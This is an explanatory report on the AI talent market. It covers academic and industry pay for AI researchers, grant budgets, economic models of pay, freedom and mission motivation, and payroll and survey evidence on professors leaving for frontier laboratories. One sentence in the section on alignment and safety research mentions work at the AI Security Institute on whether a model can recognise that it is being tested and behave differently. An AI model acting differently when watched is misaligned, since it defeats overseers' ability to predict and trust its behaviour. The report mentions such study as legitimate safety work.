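# Industry pay, the academic AI brain drain, and how money, freedom and mission shape what AI researchers work on

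## The market for AI researchers and the choices studied

Universities, companies, nonprofit institutes and governments compete to hire researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies pay far more than the other three, and since the early 2010s many professors, researchers and new PhDs have left universities to work for them. This net movement is often called the AI brain drain. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites an extreme case, a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher.

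The pay gap matters to anyone who wants more people to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A foundation or public agency with that aim usually offers research grants. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), can offer the same people several times a professor's salary. The central question is whether moderately sized grants can still draw researchers into alignment.

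### Employers and how they pay

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of a yearly survey of North American computing departments, gives a rough idea of where new researchers go. In the 2025 survey, US departments knew the first job or status of 1,515 computing doctoral graduates. Of these, 61.7% went to industry, 32.2% to academia and 2.9% to government. The departments did not know what happened to another 578, and the figures cover all of computing, not just AI.

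US universities typically pay professors for nine months of the year. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, the median nine-month salary in 2025 was about $131,000 for an assistant professor (the entry rank on the path to a permanent, tenured post) and about $204,000 for a full professor. Private universities paid more than public ones at every rank.

According to a Caltech guide for its own staff, nine-month faculty have to raise their pay for the three summer months from research funding. Under the New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Sponsored Research Summer Salary* (2019), faculty can earn up to a third of their academic-year salary this way, which equals three more months at the same monthly rate. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, normally covers only two of those months. In an example from Iowa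 State University (2023), a professor paid $107,956 for nine months earns $11,995 a month, so NSF grants can add at most about $23,990. By the same calculation, the median assistant professor in computing could receive up to about $29,000.

PhD students live on a stipend. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* reports that the median nine-month stipend in 2025–26 was about $27,400 for research assistants, who work on a professor's project while they study, and $34,000 for students on full fellowships. External grants paid for about 60% of the research assistants at US departments, so a professor without a grant often cannot take on a student. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, reports that most federally supported students and postdocs get their money through grants to universities, and the universities set their pay within federal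 guidelines.

Companies pay a salary for the whole year and add equity, a stake in the company that may turn out to be worth a fortune or very little. OpenAI has advertised a research post on misalignment at $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity. Anthropic listed a research role that called for some familiarity with AI safety at a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity, benefits and possibly incentive pay. An advertised salary range can therefore leave out a large part of the package. Equity also gives staff a reason to care how the company does. OpenAI's *Compensation Analyst, Equity & Executive Compensation* describes the purpose of equity as aligning its people with the company's long-term success.

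Government institutes pay a salary and a pension. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, makes most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, splits that pay into a civil service base and a "technical allowance". At the level where the institute expected to fill the post, the base was £44,195 and the allowance brought the total to between £85,000 and £95,000. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Careers* page. It does not count towards the pension, so the employer contributes 28.97% of the base alone, or about £12,800 a year at that level. The advertisement lists no equity.

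Nonprofit institutes are somewhere between universities and government bodies. Many rely on grants and donations, so a researcher's salary can depend on whether the institute wins its next award. The Alan Turing Institute, a British charity for research in data science and AI, has advertised a permanent post in its fundamental research division at £96,000 to £115,000. One advertisement is weak evidence about the whole sector, and pay may be quite different at a small institute that depends on each new grant.

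### What a research grant buys

A grant is a budget for a project, and the money usually goes to the university. NSF's *Proposal budget* page lists what applicants can request: salaries and wages, fringe benefits such as health insurance, equipment, travel, support for people who attend training or conferences, other direct costs such as publication and computing, and indirect costs.

Indirect costs, or overhead, are the costs of what the university supplies to all its projects, such as buildings, utilities and administration. Each university negotiates a rate with the federal government and charges that percentage of the eligible direct costs on top of them.

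*Chapter II*, the part of NSF's guide that covers budgets, limits the professor's own pay because NSF treats research as a normal part of a professor's job, which the regular salary already covers during the academic year. The two-month limit applies to all of a person's NSF grants combined, so a second grant does not raise it. NSF can approve more if the applicant justifies it, and universities have some room to shift money after the award. NSF also pays for specialised computers that the project needs and cannot otherwise get, but usually not for office equipment.

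Little of the total award reaches the professor. Suppose an assistant professor on the median salary wins $600,000 over three years, and the university charges 50% overhead on every direct cost.

| Use of the money | Three-year total |
|---|---|
| University overhead | $200,000 |
| Professor's summer pay, two months a year | $87,000 |
| One PhD student, at the median research assistant rate for twelve months a year | $110,000 |
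| Left for benefits, tuition, computing, travel and other staff | $203,000 |

The professor personally receives about 15% of the grant, before tax. A professor who already had two months of summer pay from another NSF grant would gain no extra income. Three years at the bottom of the OpenAI range above would pay $885,000 in salary, before any equity.

Valuing the grant at $87,000 would be just as misleading, because the rest pays for a student and computing time, which a researcher may want more than a higher income. A company also provides colleagues and computing, which its advertised salary doesn't include. A fair comparison has to compare personal income and research resources separately. Private funders set their own rules on salary and overhead, so a foundation grant can be split very differently.

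### Alignment, safety and capabilities research

According to OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Alignment Science*, the team studies how to train models to understand what users are asking for, act on it within safety constraints, check what they did and report their limitations honestly.

Safety research includes alignment, but also evaluation (testing what a model can and will do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it), robustness (keeping it reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) and preventing misuse. For instance, a team at the AI Security Institute studies whether a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which people need to know to predict how it will act after release.

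Capabilities research mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. In a listing for a model-training role, Anthropic gives examples such as comparing the computing efficiency of different model designs and spreading a training run over thousands of chips. The same list includes tools for visualising a model's internals, which a safety researcher might also build. Because the two fields overlap, a count of "safety researchers" will depend on how the person counting defines them.

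### Three decisions

Discussion of the brain drain tends to run together three decisions:

1. which sector to work in;
2. which employer or team to join;
3. which topic to study in a given job.

Pay can change one of these choices without changing the others. Ana, an invented example, is an assistant professor who earns $131,000 for nine months and studies how to train language models with less computing power.

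Suppose a company offers Ana $400,000 and equity to continue her alignment research, and she accepts. She has changed sector, and therefore employer, but not topic. The university has lost a teacher and supervisor, but the amount of alignment research in the world is the same. If a rival company then hires her for $100,000 more, she changes only her employer.

Now suppose Ana turns the first company down and accepts a three-year grant from a foundation to study whether language models hide their mistakes. She hires a student and drops her work on training costs. Her topic has changed, but her sector, employer and nine-month salary have not. In another version, the university hears of the company's offer and gives her a $30,000 raise, and she stays and continues the same work. Pay may well have kept her there, but a record of job moves would not show it.

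The decisions affect one another. A professor can usually pick a new topic without asking anyone, whereas a company employee may have to change teams. Some employers have a narrow purpose, so choosing to work for one also decides much of a researcher's topic. Researchers can sometimes work in both sectors. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that many top corporate laboratories used to let established academics keep a part-time university post. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, told Sternlicht that such arrangements had declined because companies now pay for full-time commitment, but other professors had seen no change.

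A grant meant to keep Ana from leaving for a company has to make up for a large difference in income, and the rules on summer pay make that hard. If she has already decided to stay, a grant meant to change what she studies has to make up only for the time, output and standing she would lose by leaving a subject she knows. These losses may be large too, particularly for someone with a reputation in another field, but they have no fixed relation to what OpenAI pays. So evidence that high salaries pull people out of universities is little help in judging whether a modest grant could change the topics of those who remain.

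### Motives and evidence

Economists use the term nonpecuniary motive for any reason to take a job other than pay. Two such motives matter most for researchers. A taste for science is the value a researcher puts on choosing problems, publishing results and earning recognition from peers. Mission motivation is the value a worker puts on the good they expect the work to do. The AI Security Institute appeals to both when it advertises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and direct influence on how governments handle AI.

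The two motives can lead to different responses when a grant comes with a set topic. A researcher with a strong taste for science and no particular concern about AI risk may dislike being told to work on alignment and prefer unrestricted funding. Someone who cares about the mission might gladly accept an assigned problem, but might already be doing alignment work, in which case the grant supports that person without adding a newcomer to the field.

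These motives are hard to measure because of selection, meaning that two groups differ because different people chose to enter them. If professors care more about academic freedom than company scientists do, university life may have taught them to value it, or people who cared less about it may have left. A simple comparison of the two groups cannot separate these explanations. Pay comparisons have the same problem, since the people companies hire might have earned more than their colleagues anywhere.

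Employment records show who moved, when, and for how much, but not why. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. It found that earnings rose 63% after a permanent move to industry, relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Sternlicht's article describes a promising PhD whom both Google and Northwestern University wanted to hire. Google arranged for him to talk with its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive Sundar Pichai. If he had joined, payroll records would have shown his salary, but not how much it mattered to him compared with the attention or Google's computers.

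Surveys ask about motives directly, but respondents can say that freedom matters more than money without giving up any pay. Studies of real job offers are stronger on this point, because they compare offers that the same person had to choose between. Field experiments can establish cause. In these, an employer advertises the same job to randomly chosen applicants at a higher wage, or with more emphasis on its social purpose. Most of these experiments took place in other occupations, so applying their results to AI researchers requires judging how similar the groups are. Evaluations of past grant programmes come closest to what a funder wants to know. The better ones compare scientists who narrowly won a grant with scientists who narrowly missed one, and track where both groups then worked and what they studied. However, few of those scientists were being recruited by a frontier laboratory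 at the time.

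## What economic theory predicts about pay, freedom and mission

### Compensating differentials

If two jobs require the same skill, the employer offering the more pleasant one can usually pay less. Economists call the pay difference that offsets a job's other features a compensating differential. Delfgaauw and Dur (2002), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, trace the idea to Adam Smith and cite Sherwin Rosen's 1986 work for its modern form.

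In a simple version, a researcher's satisfaction with a job equals ln(wage) + θ. The natural logarithm, ln, makes an extra $10,000 matter less to someone who already earns a lot. θ (theta) is the value of everything about the job except pay. Set θ at zero for a company job, so that the university's θ measures how much better or worse it is in other respects. The researcher is indifferent between the two when

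ln(university wage) + θ = ln(company wage)

which rearranges to

university wage ÷ company wage = e^(−θ).

A researcher with a θ of 0.5 will accept 61% of the company's pay, and one with a θ of 1 will accept 37%. Ana, the assistant professor on $131,000, needs a θ of at least 1.12 to turn down $400,000. Two months of summer pay would bring her income to about $160,000 and lower the θ she needs to 0.92. If Ana cares more about the company's computers and colleagues than about her freedom, her θ is negative, and the university would have to pay her more than the company does.

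The logarithm matters a lot at high salaries. A researcher with a θ of 0.5 would give up $39,000 a year to avoid a $100,000 company job, but $157,000 to avoid a $400,000 one. If freedom were instead worth a fixed $50,000 a year to the same person, any company could hire them by offering $50,001 more than the university. The two versions give similar answers when companies pay slightly more than universities, but very different ones when companies pay three times as much.

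### Why the last person hired sets the discount

People differ in θ, and an employer that cannot observe it has to offer a wage high enough to attract the least enthusiastic person it needs to hire. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers whose θ for working at a nonprofit institute is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Companies would hire any of them at $400,000, and the institutes pay all their researchers the same wage.

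| Researchers the institutes employ | θ of the last person hired | Wage the institutes must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 | $60,000 |
| 500 | 1.0 | $147,000 |
| 900 | 0.2 | $327,000 |

When the institutes employ 500 people, the average employee has a θ of 1.5 and would have worked for about $89,000. This doesn't lower the wage bill, because the 500th person will not come for less than $147,000. The first 50 can be hired for less because they care most about the work, but few people care that much. If companies then double their offers to $800,000 and the institutes keep paying $147,000, only about 150 of the 500 will remain.

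A foundation that has hired twenty alignment researchers at low salaries therefore can't assume it will be able to hire the next two hundred at the same pay.

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) points out a related problem with studies that compare several job offers to the same scientist, such as Scott Stern's. These studies only cover people who would consider both sectors. If some scientists would join a company for 25% more pay and others would not join at any wage, such a study will find a differential of 25% and miss the second group.

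### Who should control a research project

The usual economic case for public research funding is that companies invest too little in discoveries that others can copy. Aghion and colleagues set copying aside and looked at who decides what a scientist works on.

In their model, a project must pass through several stages to yield a product. At each stage a scientist can take the practical approach, which may advance the project, or an alternative one, which does not. Scientists learn which approach they prefer only after seeing the problem, and they prefer the practical one with probability α (alpha). Working on the approach they like less costs them z, measured in money.

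A university lets its scientists choose their approach, so it can hire them at R, the pay they could get in another profession. A company always requires the practical approach. Its scientists expect to dislike that work with probability 1 − α, so they demand R + (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay that would make up for doing work they dislike.

Let p be the chance that the practical approach succeeds and W the value of reaching the next stage. The expected payoffs are

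company: pW − R − (1 − α)z

university: αpW − R.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − α)(pW − z), so the company does better whenever pW is greater than z. α doesn't affect whether the company does better, because the company's control changes what scientists do only when they would have preferred the alternative, and those are the occasions for which it pays them extra.

Suppose R is $100,000, z is $300,000, and α is 0.5, which gives the university scientist even odds. The company wage is then $250,000. The project has three stages, each with a 30% chance of success, and the product is worth $12 million. Working backwards from the last stage gives the following.

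| Stage | pW | Company's expected payoff | University's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | $3,600,000 | $3,350,000 | $1,700,000 |
| 2 | $1,005,000 | $755,000 | $402,500 |
| 1 | $226,500 | −$23,500 | $13,250 |

The company should run the last two stages. It would lose money on the first, but a university could still run that stage at a net gain. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best for a company to run an early stage and a university a later one, even if the chance of success varies between stages.

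They also consider the case where the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research. The company then has to beat z plus the expected value of those new lines, so it is better to leave the project in a university for longer. A company that owned the idea would direct its staff away from the alternative approach, because the new lines are too far from a product to be worth funding at company wages.

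In the model, both sectors have the same chance of success, which is doubtful in AI because some experiments need more computing power than a university has. If a shortage of computing cut the university's chance at stage 1 from 30% to 20%, its expected payoff would fall to about −$24,500, and neither sector would start the project. A grant that paid for computing could get the project started without raising anyone's salary.

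Real companies allow some freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In an extended version of the model, managers must put effort into learning enough about a project to direct it, and they put in more as the payoff gets closer. If managers in the example stepped in only 40% of the time, the company could pay a scientist $160,000 instead of $250,000. The model therefore predicts that companies will give scientists the most freedom on early work, and that both control and pay will rise as the work gets closer to a product.

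Universities can also use mild incentives. Suppose a scientist's dislike of the practical approach amounts to $20,000 in 60% of cases and $720,000 in the other 40%, which keeps the average at $300,000. A university could pay a base of $90,000 and a $20,000 bonus for taking the practical approach. The average cost per scientist would be $106,000, and the share of time spent on the practical approach would rise from 50% to 80%. Raising it to 100% would take a bonus of $720,000, far more than the company's $250,000 wage.

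A research grant for a set topic works much like that bonus. For a foundation that cares about alignment, the "practical" approach is whatever advances alignment, whether or not it leads to a product. A modest sum could persuade researchers who are nearly indifferent between topics to switch, but persuading those who strongly prefer their own topic would be very expensive.

### Matching people to a mission

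In Aghion and colleagues' model, scientists care about control over their work but not about the employer's goals. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, study workers who do care about those goals. In their model, an employee's effort determines the chance that a project succeeds. The employer cannot observe that effort, so it can only pay a bonus for success.

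Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and the effort needed for a probability e of success is as burdensome to the employee as losing e²/2 million dollars. An employee who cares only about money chooses e equal to the bonus for success in millions of dollars. The employer does best by offering a $300,000 bonus, which gives a 30% chance of success. If the employee shares the employer's mission and values success at $200,000 for its own sake, the best bonus falls to $200,000 and the chance of success rises to 40%. An employee who valued success as much as the employer did would need no bonus.

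The theory predicts that raising any one person's bonus increases their effort, but that across mission-driven organisations, those with the smallest bonuses get the most effort, because their staff share the mission.

Competition from companies limits this saving. When jobs are plentiful, as they are for AI researchers, an employee can always leave for a profit-making company, so the mission-driven employer has to make staying at least as attractive. In the example, it can still pay a bonus $200,000 below the company's, but it must add a dollar for every further dollar companies add to theirs. This pressure disappears if ordinary workers cannot find jobs at companies.

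Besley and Ghatak also consider outside donors who give money on condition that an organisation changes its mission. Such a condition may make the staff less motivated, so they achieve less. When employer and employee can agree on the mission in advance, a compromise between their preferred versions may get more done than either side's ideal. This gives alignment funders a reason to let researchers shape the question. A professor who studies how neural networks generalise (handle cases unlike their training data) might work hard on a safety question close to that subject and halfheartedly on one the funder chose.

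People who care about a mission may still refuse low-paid work on it. Heyes (2003), in *The Economics of Vocation*, distinguishes people who want to do the worthy work themselves from people who only want it done. Someone of the second kind who cares about teaching would be just as happy to work in a bank and pay someone else to teach. Similarly, a researcher who cares deeply about AI risk but only wants more alignment research done could turn down a low-paid alignment job, take a company job paying $400,000, and donate part of the salary to fund another researcher.

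### Low pay as a filter

Heyes used the first kind of motivation to argue that raising pay can lower the quality of a workforce, with nursing as his example. Nurses with a vocation give better care than any contract could enforce, and they accept lower pay because they get a benefit from the job on top of the wage. A higher wage attracts more people both with and without a vocation, but it lowers the share who have one.

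That conclusion depends on Heyes's assumption that people with and without a vocation have the same range of outside offers. An example shows what happens without that assumption. Of 4,000 researchers, 800 value doing alignment research as much as an extra $100,000 a year. The other 3,200 have outside offers spread evenly between $100,000 and $500,000. An institute advertises one wage, and everyone who prefers the job applies.

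| Outside offers of motivated researchers | Motivated applicants at $150,000 | Motivated applicants at $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else's | 300 of 700 (43%) | 500 of 1,700 (29%) |
| $100,000 higher | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) |
| $125,000 higher | 50 of 450 (11%) | 250 of 1,450 (17%) |

In the first row, the raise lowers the share of motivated researchers in the pool, as Heyes predicts. In the last row, it increases that share, because motivated researchers have such good alternatives that the low wage had kept most of them out. The effect reverses at the point where the extra pay motivated researchers can get elsewhere, compared with other researchers, equals the value they put on the work.

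Better outside offers often reflect greater ability, so the effect of a raise depends on how ability and motivation are related. *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* (Barigozzi, Burani and Raggi, 2014) finds that if the two are unrelated, or abler people are less motivated, a raise attracts abler but less motivated applicants. If abler people are slightly more motivated, a raise can increase both average ability and average motivation. If they are much more motivated, the ablest may already have come for the mission, and over some range of wages a raise can lower both. Nobody can tell from theory alone which case describes AI researchers.

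The share of motivated applicants may also be the wrong measure. In every row of the table, the raise brings in 200 more motivated researchers. An institute that hires at random from the pool should worry about the share, but a funder that can recognise motivated applicants benefits from the larger number. Similarly, in Delfgaauw and Dur's model, a higher advertised wage makes an employer more likely to fill a post but lowers the expected motivation of the person it hires. The second effect disappears if the employer can observe motivation or if applicants can credibly show it.

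Past publications and a detailed proposal give a grant committee some evidence of motivation, though a researcher can also describe existing work in safety terms. Delfgaauw and Dur also found a problem with keeping pay secret. Because applying takes time, candidates who expect an employer to offer the least they would accept have no reason to apply. The employer has to commit in advance to a minimum wage to get any applicants.

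Heyes's argument drew direct opposition, including a 2006 reply, *Why a well-paid nurse is a better nurse*. An obvious objection is that a caring person may also have a family to support. Fedele (2015), in *Well-Paid Nurses are Good Nurses*, notes that Heyes's prediction conflicts with empirical evidence and offers a model that describes motivation in more detail.

In Heyes's model, employers can attract motivated people without cutting pay. Nurses with a vocation get an extra benefit only from time spent with patients, so jobs with more of that time attract more of them. Similarly, if someone values a year of full-time alignment research at $100,000, a post that leaves 60% of their time for it is worth only $60,000 to them on top of the salary. Cutting administrative work could then be as attractive to that person as a large raise.

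### Low pay now for higher pay later

A researcher may also accept low pay as an investment. Suppose Ben, who has just finished a PhD, cares only about money. A company offers him $160,000 a year, and a university institute offers him $80,000 a year for three years of open research. He expects the papers he publishes there to raise his later salary by $60,000 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, the three years cost him about $218,000 in lost pay and the later gain is worth about $400,000, so he takes the institute's offer.

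An economist who saw only the two starting salaries would conclude from the formula above that Ben's θ is at least 0.69, when it is actually zero. Publishing, freedom and respected colleagues can be pleasant in themselves and also raise later pay, so a single choice between two offers cannot distinguish a taste for science from a desire for higher pay later.

This also weakens the case for low pay as a filter. A low-paying alignment fellowship might attract both people who care about the mission and people who want a frontier lab to notice them. The funder may not mind if the second group later do alignment research at a company, but if they move to capabilities research, the fellowship has paid for part of their training.

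Career stage is one way to tell whether researchers accept lower pay out of preference or as an investment. Someone close to retirement has few years left to earn back the lost pay, so a large discount at that age suggests a real preference. A discount that shrinks steadily with age, or disappears in jobs where the researcher cannot publish, looks more like investment.

### Predictions to test

Several of these predictions concern scientists choosing or changing jobs. If scientists accept lower pay for freedom, one with several offers should find that the freer jobs pay less. Researchers who join a company should move to work closer to a product. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues similarly predict in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* that private-sector researchers concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents. If researchers who move to companies keep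 working on the same long-range questions, either companies allow more freedom than the basic model assumes or those questions are closer to a product than they appear.

As company pay rises, the first academics to leave should be those who were nearly indifferent between university and company jobs, so those who remain should have a stronger preference for university life. Another raise of the same percentage may lead fewer or more people to leave, depending on how many are nearly indifferent by then.

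Experiments that randomly vary advertised pay can show which row of the table above fits a given occupation. If higher pay attracts more applicants without lowering their average motivation, low pay was keeping motivated people out.

The bonus example implies that grants for a set topic should mostly attract researchers whose work is already close to it, and that doubling the grant should bring in few more people from distant fields. If researchers from distant fields do switch for modest sums, they care less about choosing their topic than Aghion and colleagues assume.

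## Employment and earnings records on moves from universities to firms

The most detailed evidence on how many AI researchers leave universities, and what they earn afterwards, comes from payroll records. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. The 63% rise in earnings mentioned in the first section is from this working paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed.

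### How the study linked papers to jobs

Most earlier studies tracked researchers by the affiliations on their papers, which misses people who join a company and stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues instead combined Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database that lists each author's name, papers and institution, with US Census Bureau job records, which show each worker's employer and quarterly earnings. The job records draw on state unemployment insurance and cover over 95% of private-sector employment.

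The two sources share no identification number. For each author, the team searched for people with the same name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, then kept the person whose job records showed work there within two years of publication. This method matched 63% of author-paper pairs. The team counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was AI or a closely related field, such as machine learning, computer vision or mathematical optimisation.

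Two definitions affect almost every result. "Industry" means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and nonprofit institutes that study alignment. A person counts as a researcher from their first paper, so a PhD student on the university payroll who publishes, graduates and joins Google appears in the data as an academic who left for industry.

By these definitions, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The number of AI researchers the team found in academia also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry grew faster, from 3,500 to 22,500. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

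### The measured pay gap

The pay gap widened most among the highest earners. The table shows the minimum earnings, in 2015 dollars, for the top 1% and top 10% of researchers in each sector.

| | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2001 | Academia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

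At the 99th percentile of pay for AI researchers, industry paid twice as much as academia in 2001 and almost five times as much in 2021. The gap grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year, an increase of about 400%. The same gap among scientists in all fields grew by 75%.

Only about 225 of the 22,500 researchers in industry around 2020 earned more than the top 1% figure. The gap between industry and academia was much smaller for average pay. From 2011 to 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged about $113,000 and $77,000.

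In the previous section's simple model, an academic who could earn five times as much at a company needs a θ of at least 1.6 to stay. At the 2001 ratio, the minimum was 0.68, and for a man on average pay in the later period it is about 0.53. These figures assume that academics could earn as much as industry researchers at the same rank. That may be wrong, because the skills that put someone in the top 1% at a university may be worth less to a company.

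Average real pay for AI researchers in academia fell by 22% over the period, although it barely changed for scientists in general. Akcigit and colleagues think the likely cause is a growing share of PhD students and adjuncts (teachers on temporary or part-time contracts), whose recorded pay is low. The academic average is therefore a poor guide to what professors earn, and comparing it with the industry average exaggerates what a typical professor would gain by leaving.

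For the highest earners, the records probably understate industry pay instead. They include money from exercised stock options and vested shares, which the employee owns outright, but leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the value of shares. The earnings data also stop in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and competition for researchers intensified, so they don't cover what frontier laboratories pay now.

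### Who leaves, and where they go

The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. The rate was much higher among those under 40, where it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, than among those aged 40 or over, where it rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. Roughly 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, so a sizeable minority returned to academia.

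Researchers under 30 mostly went to firms in the information sector or in professional, scientific and technical services, which include much of the computing business. Those over 45 were much less likely to join the information sector and tended to go into healthcare. Universities therefore also lose researchers for reasons other than hiring by frontier laboratories, as when a professor of medical imaging takes a job at a hospital.

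After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, younger researchers moved more often to large, established firms. Their yearly rate of moving to firms over 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that the transformer gave an advantage to companies with a lot of data and computing power. However, part of the increase may result from how established firms were defined. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have passed the 20-year mark in 2018, and anyone it hired after that would count as joining an established firm.

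Some academics take company work without giving up their university job. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. For researchers in all fields, both measures stayed about the same. The true figures are higher because these records leave out payments to consultants and contractors, which US companies report on different tax forms.

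### What changes after a move

To reduce selection bias, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved to another academic employer in the same period. Their event study lines people up by the year they moved and follows them from three years before the move to three years after.

Everyone in the comparison had worked in academia for the four years before the move. The people who left had to stay out of academia for the year of the move and the next three years, which excludes short visits to industry. The study drops the year just before the move, when people may be looking for a job and working less, and uses the year before that as its baseline. It estimates how much the gap between those who left and those who stayed has changed since the baseline, comparing people of similar age in the same field and year.

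Suppose that people who join companies go from two papers a year to one, and people who change university go from three to four. The first group's output is multiplied by ½ and the second group's by 4/3. The estimate is the ratio of the two, ½ ÷ 4/3 = 0.375, or 62.5% fewer papers.

The published coefficients give the following changes for people who moved to industry, relative to people who moved within academia.

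| Years since the move | Papers per year | Patents per year | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25% | +240% | +34% |
| 1 | −49% | +1,230% | +45% |
| 2 | −59% | +640% | +57% |
| 3 | −65% | +530% | +63% |

Researchers who leave for firms publish gradually less, perhaps because they are still publishing work they did at the university. By the third year, their chance of publishing anything in a given year has fallen 30 percentage points from a starting level of 65%.

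The percentage increase in patents is large because the starting rate was low. The people who left averaged 0.06 patents a year before moving, so a 530% increase brings them to about two patents every five years. The estimate is also imprecise, and its standard error is consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 120% to 1,700%. The fall in papers is estimated much more precisely, at between 57% and 71%.

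The 63% rise in earnings started from a low base. Before the move, the people who left for industry earned about 37% less than those who later changed university, and they published 2.1 papers a year against 3.4. If their earnings then grew 63% more, they ended up only about 3% ahead. These starting averages are not adjusted for age or field, but they suggest that many of the people who left were postdocs or students near the start of their careers. The 63% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a tenured professor would gain by joining OpenAI. For scientists in general, the comparable rise was 23%.

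Before the moves, papers, patents and earnings followed similar trends in both groups of AI researchers. This makes it less likely that the people who left were already gradually giving up publishing, but some may have suddenly decided to stop writing papers and joined a company for that reason. The results therefore describe people who chose to leave, and a professor whom a company had to persuade might behave differently. The results also count papers regardless of topic, so a researcher who published less but switched to alignment would appear only as a drop in publications.

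### Faculty losses and unfilled posts

Payroll records include everyone who has published, from first-year students to department heads. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys departments specifically about faculty, and departures to industry appear rare in its results. According to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 109 departments and similar units reported 267 losses in 2025.

| Reason for leaving | Number | Share |
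|---|---|---|
| Retired | 105 | 39% |
| Took an academic post elsewhere | 101 | 38% |
| Took a non-academic post | 20 | 7.5% |
| Switched to part-time | 11 | 4% |
| Died, other or unknown | 30 | 11% |

The units that reported staff numbers had roughly 3,570 tenured and tenure-track professors, so the 20 departures were about 0.6% of them, not far from the 1.1% yearly rate among older AI researchers in the payroll data. The survey covers all of computing and does not identify AI specialists, who may leave more often. If a fifth of these professors worked on AI and all 20 departures came from that fifth, the rate among AI professors would be 2.8%.

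Hiring may be a bigger problem than departures. Departments tried to fill 388 assistant professor posts and filled 303, or 78%. They filled 72% of full professor posts and only 57% of associate professor posts, though there were few of either. Among the main reasons units gave for unfilled posts, 46% were that candidates had turned down the offer and 21% were that the unit had not found anyone who met its goals. CRA does not record where the candidates went. Some surely joined companies, but candidates who turn down one university often join another.

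The total number of professors also fell in 2025. Among 89 units that reported every year, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6%, associate professors 1.1% and full professors 5.4%. It was the first year since the series began in 2020 in which all three ranks fell, though there were still 20% more assistant professors than in 2020.

People also move from industry to universities. Of about 414 new hires whose origin the units reported, 55 came from industry, more than twice the number who left for non-academic jobs. But most of those 55 took teaching or other non-tenure-track posts. A department can therefore lose research capacity while its headcount stays the same, for example when a well-known researcher leaves and an experienced engineer is hired to teach programming.

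### Professors at the frontier laboratories

By July 2026, The Atlantic had identified more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of its article. Observers thought the true number was higher. Anthropic had recently hired the head of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland and a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin.

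The technology news site The Information compiled names of departing academics and found that departures had sped up, according to a Chinese summary of its report in Zhang (张), *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply this year. He expected most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there, because it would be very hard to return to supervising students with little equipment after using a company's computing resources.

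Companies are also recruiting outside computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that since May, Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia to study how AI affects jobs. In September, the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away from Stanford this year.

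### Why the counts look so different

The survey and the press reports can both be right. The survey counts one year's losses, while The Atlantic counted everyone it could find at the four companies, including people who might have arrived years ago. The survey also covers only computing, so it would miss the economists, physicists and philosophers on The Atlantic's list.

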